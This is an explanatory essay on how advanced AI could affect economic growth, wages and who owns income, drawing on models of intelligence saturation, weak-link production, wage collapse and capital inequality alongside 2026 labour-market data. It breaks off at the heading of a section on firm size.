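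The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Developers achieved this growth by using more and better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, so when runs stop getting longer, growth will slow unless developers add chips even faster.

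For a while, the developers of leading AI models can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year. But suppose a training run uses 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, which grows 2.6-fold a year. If the hardware for such runs grew fivefold a year, a single run would need all of the world's capacity after about seven years. To avoid this, the world would have to build chips and data centres much faster, and capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

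If the computing power used for training could grow only as fast as world capacity, it would increase about 14,000-fold in ten years instead of nearly 10 million-fold. That would still be enormous growth, and better software could add to it, but software research needs computers too. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. A hundredfold increase in automated researchers would therefore speed up progress by much less than a hundredfold if the computers available for experiments grew only 2.5-fold.

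## Whether more intelligence keeps raising economic output

Economic output could have a ceiling even if intelligence has none, because output also depends on other resources. AI researchers who run out of computers have to wait, no matter how many researchers there are. The rest of the economy has similar constraints. A better-designed bridge still needs steel and welders, and a new drug needs patients willing to try it.

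Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that economists study the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. Economists already study this for labour, land and capital. An air force with no spare planes gains little from another pilot, and an economy short of other inputs may likewise gain little from another intelligent machine.

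### What holds intelligence back

Amodei lists five limiting factors: the pace of the physical world, missing data, chaos, the laws of physics and people. He thinks people's laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.

He expects most of these limits to loosen with time. Clever machines could invent laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals, build a bigger particle accelerator to supply missing data, or help improve the clinical trial system. He therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

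Biology is his main example. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.

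The CRISPR story shows that someone could have had the idea sooner, but it takes experiments to find out how many equally promising ideas would have failed. Amodei himself expects diminishing returns to intelligence, with other factors eventually limiting the pace of progress. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that a much smarter AI would find no way around those limits.

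### A model with two sectors

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu model this question in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything a person could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a person or a machine on site. A surgeon's work is physical in this sense, even though it takes a lot of thought.

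If *P* is what the physical sector supplies and *I* is what the intelligence sector supplies, then with equal weights total output is

(½*P*^*ρ* + ½*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is 1 − 1/*σ*, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors. If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

2 ÷ (1/*P* + 1/*I*)

A workshop where every job takes an hour of planning and then an hour of building follows this rule. If planning becomes instantaneous, the workshop completes twice as many jobs, and no further improvement in planning will help. Here is the output for several elasticities when *P* stays at 1:

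| Intelligence | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.6 | *σ* = 0.9 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.8 | 512 | Unlimited |

When the elasticity is below 1, the two sectors are complements and output has a ceiling, which Kording and Marinescu call *intelligence saturation*. Output has no ceiling when the elasticity is above 1, because the sectors are then substitutes. Much of the dispute between economists and AI researchers is therefore about the value of this elasticity, which could be measured.

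Someone planning for the next few decades needs to know roughly how large the elasticity is, but can usually ignore whether it is above or below 1. At an elasticity of 0.9, output has a ceiling, but intelligence would have to rise about seven-billion-fold for output to get halfway to it. A hundredfold rise in intelligence multiplies output by 7.5 if the elasticity is 0.9 and by about 13 if it is 1.1.

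The ceiling also depends on the weight given to each sector. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulations, the physical sector has a weight of only a fifth and the elasticity is 0.6, so the ceiling is about 11 times the starting output instead of 2.8 times. They chose that weight to illustrate a pattern in wages, not because they had measured it.

Output can keep growing after saturation because the ceiling is proportional to *P*. If the physical sector grows by 3% a year, so does the ceiling. Capital in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. With unlimited intelligence and complementary sectors, output would jump once and then grow only as fast as the physical sector.

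### What the elasticity is likely to be

Nobody has measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical inputs directly. Kording and Marinescu took their figure of 0.6 from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, reasoning that workers supply something like intelligence and machines supply something physical. The comparison is rough because factory workers also lift, carry and assemble. In his blog post *Intelligence saturation*, Kording complains that everything depends on this number and nobody is measuring it.

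If a high elasticity, such as 2, applied to the whole economy, output at an intelligence of 100 would still be 25 even if the physical sector disappeared. That would be odd for food, housing and transport, which need physical inputs that recipes and designs can't fully replace. For these goods, the sectors must be complements once physical inputs get scarce enough.

But the elasticity may rise over time. For example, a company can replace flights to meetings with video calls, substituting a virtual service for a physical one. Kording and Marinescu accept that technical progress could make such replacements easier. An elasticity measured over a few years, when factories and habits change little, may therefore be too low for forecasts over several decades.

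### Weak links

Economists also describe complements as *weak links*. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring had stiffened in the cold. The crew would have died even if every other part had worked perfectly. The economist Michael Kremer developed a theory of production from this idea in 1993, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied it to AI. They concluded that growth could explode if AI took over all production and all research, but that hard-to-improve sectors might prevent this.

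Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

With a share of one half and an elasticity of 0.5, the answer is 2, as in the two-sector model. Other cases look like this:

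| Unlimited supply of | Share of output | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Work done at a computer | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All human work | 67% | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which even unlimited office work would make Americans only 19% richer.

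That figure is too low for the long run because it excludes anything the displaced office workers would produce in other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. Companies would also build more machinery, which would raise the gain further.

Computers support the weak-link view. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Those computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, however, and an AI that could also choose the matrix would remove that weak link.

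Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests that productivity growth depends most on the range of tasks machines can do. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The exact percentage is doubtful, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". But the conclusion agrees with the formula, in which automating a new task removes a weak link, while improving a machine at its existing tasks adds less and less to output.

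### Research has weak links too

Intelligence might still transform the economy by speeding up invention. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to research. About a third of research spending pays for equipment, buildings and materials, and the rest pays for people. With an elasticity of 0.5, making everything that third pays for infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do this for only half of it, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

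The results are very different if AI also takes over work from researchers. With infinitely capable machines, progress would be 4 times as fast if AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 times as fast if it took over half, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. So a competent AI that can do nearly every task may speed up research more than a brilliant one that can do only half.

Benjamin Jones supports his choice of elasticity with an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams of people, who differ far less in ability from one another than from advanced AI, so the same elasticity may not apply to AI.

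The share of tasks that AI can do also varies by field. Pure mathematics and software consist almost entirely of thought, so Benjamin Jones expects that superintelligence could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 are a poor guide to how fast medicine will improve.

A second set of weak links, in the economy itself, can then limit how much faster research in some fields raises output. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". If productivity rose a hundredfold in half of all industries and stayed the same in the other half, total output would only about double, assuming an elasticity of substitution between industries of 0.5. But Jones notes that much smaller gains would still matter. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be nearly 50 times as rich after 150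 years, instead of about 15 times.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Charles Jones and Tonetti combine both effects in a simulation. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and the research leads to more automation. They run it once with machines improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, and once with all machines improving as fast as computers have.

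Under the first assumption, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Under the second, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer version that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth under the second assumption reaches 13% by 2040.

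As in models of self-improving AI, the infinity only marks where the model breaks down. The slow case is less reassuring than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

Φ × *n* ÷ (1 − Φ)

where *n* is the growth rate of the population. They put Φ at 0.95 and *n* at 1%, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, though only after many generations. If Φ were 0.90, it would settle at 9%, and if Φ were 0.98, at 49%. Above 1, growth explodes. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough from historical data to choose between these futures.

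Some critics think even the fast simulation is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Charles Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of their disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

### Robots that build robots

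The two-sector model has a ceiling because the physical input stays fixed. If AI can design robots, and robots can build factories, power stations and more robots, the physical input can grow too. This is the best argument for *explosive growth*, which the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define as the world economy growing 30% a year, according to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*.

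Until now, companies that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to operate them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this would change if AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour. At first, AI could draw up designs and direct human workers. The rewards for automating manual work would then be enormous, and more power stations and chip factories would provide computing power for still more AI.

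Suppose a robot costs $20,000, including its share of factories and power stations, and does work worth $40,000 a year after running costs. If its owner spends half of that on new robots, the number of robots doubles every year. After ten years there are about 1,000 times as many. The robots don't have to be smarter than people or improve over time for this to happen. If some of them also did research that made the next robots cheaper, growth would speed up.

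Growth under full automation depends on how much output each dollar of capital produces. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, the economy has machinery and buildings worth two and a half years of output, invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If robots did all the work and these ratios stayed the same, the economy would grow by only 3% a year. To grow by 30% a year while investing half its output, it would need to produce 70 cents a year from each dollar of capital, compared with 40 cents now. That increase is large but not absurd for factories that run day and night without staff.

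Kording and Marinescu assume that people will remain cheaper than robots for much physical work. They cite an estimate that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The price of using AI falls much faster, halving about every six months. A reader of Kording's blog replied that a lack of intelligence may limit robots more than their hardware does. A robot arm that can't recognise a tangled cable is little use to an electrician, and better AI could make the same arm useful without making it cheaper. If the reader is right, robot prices are a poor guide to how fast robots will spread.

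Kording and Marinescu answer that we can redraw the boundary between the sectors. As long as some necessary tasks still need people, those tasks replace the physical sector as the limit on output. This is correct, but the limit rises as the share of such tasks shrinks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can reach at most 2 times today's level if half of today's economy still depends on people, 4 times if a quarter does and 8 times if an eighth does. If that share halved every year, the limit would double every year.

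Growth can therefore explode even if every link is essential. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which this happens if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is then about how fast automation advances and whether it ever reaches the last tasks.

### Limits that would remain

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post on an article by Charles Jones, points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. If land accounts for 5% of the economy and everything else becomes unlimited, the bottom row of the weak-link table applies. Output could rise 3.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 0.3, 20-fold if it is 0.5 and 8,000-fold if it is 0.75. Taller buildings and higher crop yields substitute other inputs for land, so this elasticity depends partly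 on engineering.

A 20-fold ceiling would still allow dramatic change. American incomes have risen about 20-fold since the 1870s, at 2% a year. An economy growing by 30% a year would grow 20-fold in a little over 11 years.

Energy sets a more distant limit. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and sunlight delivers about 8,700 times as much to Earth. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would equal all that sunlight after roughly 460 years of 2% annual growth, or 35 years of 30% growth. More efficient machines would delay this, and power stations in space could raise the limit. But growth of 30% a year on Earth alone could last only a few decades unless each unit of output needed less and less energy.

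The time it takes to build factories limits how fast output can grow, just as the time each round takes limits self-improvement. If a chip factory takes two years to complete, the supply of chips cannot double every few months for long, however good the designs are. Builders could work faster than they do now, but some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, would still take time.

Economic output also depends on what people want. When a product gets much cheaper, people usually buy more of it but spend a smaller part of their income on it, and the rest goes to things that are still scarce. Economists call a related effect *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol. Computers have become far cheaper and are now widespread, yet computing still accounts for only a few per cent of American output. If people will always pay for human teachers, musicians or athletes, the hours people are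 willing to work will limit part of the economy.

People may also insist on checking what machines do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human verification as the last weak link, which could hold back growth even if AI did 99% of the work. With unlimited AI, the 1% left to humans would cap output at 100 times today's level if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and at about 7 times if it were 0.3. This limit is partly a choice, since a company or country could check less and accept more mistakes.

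Measured output may also miss much of what AI does. Gross domestic product (GDP) values goods at their prices, so a good that becomes free can drop out of it. A ten-dollar cure for Alzheimer's disease would add almost nothing to GDP directly and might lower it, because families would spend less on care. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than any effect of AI on growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer to track the physical expansion of things like factories and power stations, because new kinds of product make GDP ambiguous.

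### What the data show

So far, AI has had much smaller effects on the whole economy than on single tasks. Kording and Marinescu review studies in which AI made workers 15% to 56% more productive at tasks such as writing and programming. But a study of Danish workers found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their time, with no effect on employment. In American surveys from August and November 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their time, which came to 1.4% across all workers, including those who didn't use AI.

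These figures are consistent with intelligence saturation, as Kording and Marinescu claim, but they are weak evidence for it. They describe the chatbots of 2024, not systems that can work for days on their own. And a worker who saves an hour may spend it resting or waiting for a colleague. Low savings may mean that intelligence has little more to add, or just that the tools were limited and few people had learned to use them.

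At the height of the computing boom of the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth, even though computers were improving rapidly. This would be expected if weak links limit growth. But it doesn't show that AI's contribution would be as small, because the computers of that time couldn't do most office work without a person.

Forecasts based on such evidence differ enormously. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much, according to Jones and Tonetti. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could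 reach 30% a year by the end of the decade.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, and it was still close to that trend when Charles Jones presented his chart in May 2026. He suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next such invention. But growth has changed pace before. Benjamin Jones notes that the industrial revolution made it 10 to 20 times as fast as it had been before 1700. The machines of the past 150 years also needed people to run them, so the steady growth of that period is good evidence about the effects of such machines but much weaker evidence about machines that can run without people.

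Growth figures over the next few years can test some of these forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, already well above the trend, and passes 6% by 2030. If growth is still near 2% then, both that simulation and Aschenbrenner's suggestion will have been wrong about the timing. But these figures can't show whether growth has a ceiling, because in the slow simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep some tasks.

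Growth figures could also rise simply because a country is building data centres, since their construction counts towards GDP whether or not the AI inside them ever makes anyone more productive.

A more direct test is how AI's share of the economy's income changes as AI gets cheaper. In the two-sector model, intelligence starts with half of all income. After a hundredfold increase in intelligence, its share falls to 1% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to 91% if the elasticity is 2. Computing's share has been small and fairly steady, which suggests that computing and other inputs are complements. Spending on AI is rising quickly, but so does spending on any successful new technology while people are still adopting it, so AI's share will be informative only once adoption slows.

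## What happens to wages and to the ownership of income

As long as some essential tasks need people, better machines make the people who do them more valuable. Once machines can do every task, workers have to compete with them on price. Wages therefore depend partly on whether the difficulty of human work has an upper limit that machines can pass.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this question by dividing work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. It ranks the tasks by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many, so the ranking often differs from what people find hard. In the model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity at any moment, and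 that level rises exponentially.

The ranking also applies to new kinds of job. Writing instructions for AI, for example, is a new job made up of familiar steps, such as deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it. If machines can do all the steps, they can do the job too.

### Why wages rise before they fall

Suppose an economy has nine machines for every worker, and a machine does any task it can do at all as fast as a person. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, Korinek and Suh's equations give the following results, where 1 is what a worker produces without machines:

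| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30% | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Early on, machines take over some of the work and each worker concentrates on the rest. The wage peaks at about 4.3, when machines can do 68% of the tasks. After that, workers crowd into so few tasks that their labour becomes less scarce. When machines can do 90% of the tasks, another worker is worth no more than another machine, even though only people can do the remaining 10%.

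More machines would postpone the fall in wages. With 99 machines per worker, labour would stay somewhat scarce until machines could do 99% of the tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race in which automation tends to lower wages, while investment in capital that complements the remaining human tasks raises them.

If the tasks humans do have a maximum complexity, machines eventually become able to do all of them. After that, no amount of saving and investment in more machines can make labour scarce again, and the wage falls to what a machine earns.

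If there is no maximum, the result depends on how much work lies at very high levels of complexity. When there is a lot of it, each advance in computing automates only a small part of what remains, and investment can keep up. With the figures that Korinek and Suh use, capital can grow by about 18% a year in the long run, which gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that need people | Long-run wage growth per year |
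|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The top row resembles the past century. Up to a rate of 9%, faster automation raises wages because there are enough machines to make use of it. Above that rate, investment falls behind automation. At 15%, wages grow by 6% a year and output by 18%, so wages rise forever while workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

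Korinek and Suh also simulate the path to full automation. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse at first but start to recover in about the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

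### The limit on human work

In this model, wages depend on whether machines can do the hardest human tasks, not on how far machines can go beyond them. Even if Chollet is right that people are close to the limit of intelligence, workers could still lose all their scarcity to machines that reason no better than they do. If machines stalled just below the hardest human tasks, those tasks could keep wages rising.

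Korinek and Suh justify the case in which the complexity of human tasks has a maximum by pointing out that the brain's computing power is finite. This is hard to dispute, since nobody can do a task that needs more computation than a brain can perform in a lifetime. An endless supply of human tasks is therefore more plausible if it has another source, such as a society's decision to reserve certain jobs for people.

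How far machines surpass people can still affect wages indirectly, through research. If research by AI keeps making both workers and machines more productive, even a worker who is worth no more than a machine will earn more each year. A shortage of land or minerals has the opposite effect. In a simulation where such resources receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though some tasks always need people. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but don't combine them in one model, so they can't say which would be stronger.

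### The cost of replacing a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing food and energy or doing science. He calls other work supplementary, and this may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. He proves that as computing power grows, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit what a growing supply of machines could produce.

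Wages then depend on the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. Suppose renting the computers to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $6. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $6 an hour. But a bookkeeper who accepts $6 will find work, because hiring her frees the computers to do something else worth $6.

This maximum doesn't fall to zero just because programs improve. If programs for every kind of work became twice as efficient, a computer would produce twice as much and cost twice as much to rent, so wages would stay the same. If only bookkeeping programs improved, the most a bookkeeper could earn would fall by nearly half. Restrepo assumes that every task requires some minimum amount of computation, so this kind of improvement eventually stops.

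Labour's share of income cannot exceed people's share of the economy's total computing power, including that of brains. If machines had nine times as much computing power as people, labour would receive at most 10% of income, and if they had 999 times as much, at most 0.1%. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could one day perform 10^54 operations a second, compared with 10^16 to 10^18 for a brain. At the higher figure, ten billion brains would together perform 10^28.

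Total wages need not fall, however. If some workers left the AI economy and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to. If that were more than they earned in the AI economy, their leaving would raise total output. But a competitive market already arranges work as productively as possible, so no such move can raise output, and total wages must be at least as high as before.

That guarantee is weak. It covers wages as a whole, so some workers could still lose a great deal. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument also fails if other inputs are scarce, because the workers who left would have to compete with data centres for land and energy. He also compares wages only with those in an economy that uses no computing power, so wages could rise during automation and then fall. In the nine-machine example, the final wage of 1 is no lower than the wage before automation, but a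 worker who had been earning 4 has lost three-quarters of that wage. Restrepo's result is therefore compatible with the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe.

How automation affects wages depends largely on what holds it back. If computing power is scarce, firms replace workers gradually and wages change smoothly. But if computing power is plentiful and only the right program is missing, pay can fall across a whole occupation at once when that program arrives.

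### Crowding into physical work

In Kording and Marinescu's two-sector model, AI takes over remote work and displaced workers move to jobs that have to be done on site. Better designs and plans make on-site workers more productive, which raises wages, but increased competition for these jobs lowers them. In the main simulation, where the amounts of AI and physical capital stay fixed, wages rise at first and fall as automation nears completion.

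If *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the sectors, the percentage change in wages from a small step of automation is

(growth in output − growth in the share of workers in physical jobs) ÷ *σ*

For example, if *σ* is 0.6, a step that raises output by 6% and the physical share by 9% lowers wages by about 5%. The formula holds when machines and workers in physical jobs are as hard to substitute for each other as the two sectors are, which Kording and Marinescu assume.

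Wages don't have to fall. In simulations where full automation of remote work takes five years and the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. They still don't fall if AI doubles only every two years, unless the elasticity is also high. At an elasticity of 1.33, they fall for a while because online services compete with on-site work. But a high elasticity also allows wages to grow without limit later.

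People keep their physical jobs in all these simulations. If robots could also do those jobs, workers would have no other jobs to move to, and Korinek and Suh's case of full automation would apply.

### Who owns the machines

When machines do all the work in the nine-machine example, their owners receive 90% of income. A worker who owned nine machines would have an income of 10, more than twice the highest wage, while one who owned none would have 1. Whether this economy makes everyone rich or leaves most people far behind therefore depends on who owns the machines.

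People's incomes also depend on what they own. Computing power may earn very high returns while it is scarce, but Korinek and Suh expect those returns to disappear once companies have built enough of it, which could take a long time. Nobody can make more land or minerals, so their owners don't face competition from new supply.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make inequality grow without limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that fortunes tend to grow faster than the rest of the economy, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital then needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when the rich saved more, returns fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

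Trammell and Patel start from how unequally Americans own things today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which robots don't need, so Trammell and Patel suggest it could be perhaps 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

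Differences in returns would then widen the gap. If two equal fortunes earn 10% and 8% a year, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a century. Some of the best investments are open only to the rich, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is bringing in equipment that makes their workers more productive.

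Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They say taxing land and other natural resources would raise too little, because these account for only about 5% of world income. Investors could easily avoid a tax by one country by putting all their new money abroad. If returns were 100% a year, they could have more than twice as much capital abroad as at home within a year, compared with most of a decade at returns of 5%.

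Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share of income falls to zero from the claim that only a global tax would then prevent extreme inequality. The distinction is useful because a country could also spread ownership more widely. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Albrecht also lists other separate questions that the argument combines, including how fast equipment wears out. If machines produce $50 of output a year but lose $30 in value, their owners gain only $20.

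Another objection is that property law may not stay stable in a world where AI does everything, a doubt that Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* attributes to the analyst Ben Thompson. This is a strong objection to forecasts of who will own the world in a century, since a fortune lasts only as long as courts and governments protect it. Trammell and Patel themselves argue that a democracy could redistribute more easily after full automation, because it would no longer need to reward hard work. It is unclear whether ordinary people would still have the political influence to demand this.

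Thompson also points out that when farming needed fewer workers, people created other valuable work. But former farm workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't yet do, so this history doesn't show what would happen if no such tasks were left.

### Work that people want from people

People may keep doing some tasks because customers or voters want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep rising even after machines could do everything.

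They also give reasons why these jobs might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend letting humans decide people's cases. A robot might do a priest's work so well that nobody could tell the difference. Restrepo makes a similar point about medicine, asking whether parents would turn down much better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch.

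These arguments are weaker where customers are paying partly for the person doing the work, not just for the result. A mother who goes to hear her son sing won't accept a better singer in his place, so no amount of computing power could replace him for her. Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply to such work. If people always spent 5% of their income on it, the wages of those who do it would grow as fast as the economy.

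Nobody knows how much people would spend on human services if machines offered good, cheap alternatives, or how many workers would share the money. A few famous singers might get most of it. In Restrepo's model, much of the remaining human work survives only because the pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

A government could also slow automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this reduces output only slightly at first and lets wages keep growing, but output is eventually a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

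### The labour market in 2026

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Unemployment was still the lowest since January 2025, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Employers had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month during the year, up from 9,700 in 2025. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years.

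AI has created some physical jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of the growth in factory and construction jobs to data centre building. Factories added 101,000 jobs from January to October and construction firms added 95,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. This resembles the shift in Kording and Marinescu's model but has a different cause, since these firms were hiring to meet new demand. These jobs could disappear if companies stopped building data centres.

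Young workers show the clearest signs of trouble. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others, leaving it 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

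Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys. In one, the Dallas Fed found that young workers' share of employment in the most exposed occupations fell only from 16.4% to 15.5% between November 2022 and September 2025. A study of complete Norwegian employment records up to March 2025 found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2026). But those records end more than a year before the American ones, and the American gap has kept widening.

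The official measure of labour's share of American output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026). For most of the post-war period it was between about 62% and 65%. By another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of all income in the third quarter, while corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

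Labour's share of income began falling decades ago, so AI can't be the main cause. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Other possible causes include globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable firms. Neiman, in *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, blames technology more than market power, because labour's share fell in countries with strong unions as well as in those with weak ones, and generally fell most where computing equipment became cheapest.

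Neiman's finding need not contradict Trammell and Patel's view that capital and labour have been complements. In the nine-machine example, labour's share falls from 100% to 50% while the tasks remain complements and the wage quadruples. Wages can therefore rise for a long time while labour's share falls, so neither the record low nor the low unemployment rate shows how close wages are to their peak.

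## How firms, markets and planning could change

Companies and markets help people work together even though each person knows little, thinks slowly and finds bargaining expensive. Machines that know more, think faster and bargain at almost no cost could make some of these arrangements unnecessary. But institutions also exist because people want different things and because someone has to answer for mistakes, and more intelligence doesn't remove those reasons.

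### The size of firms

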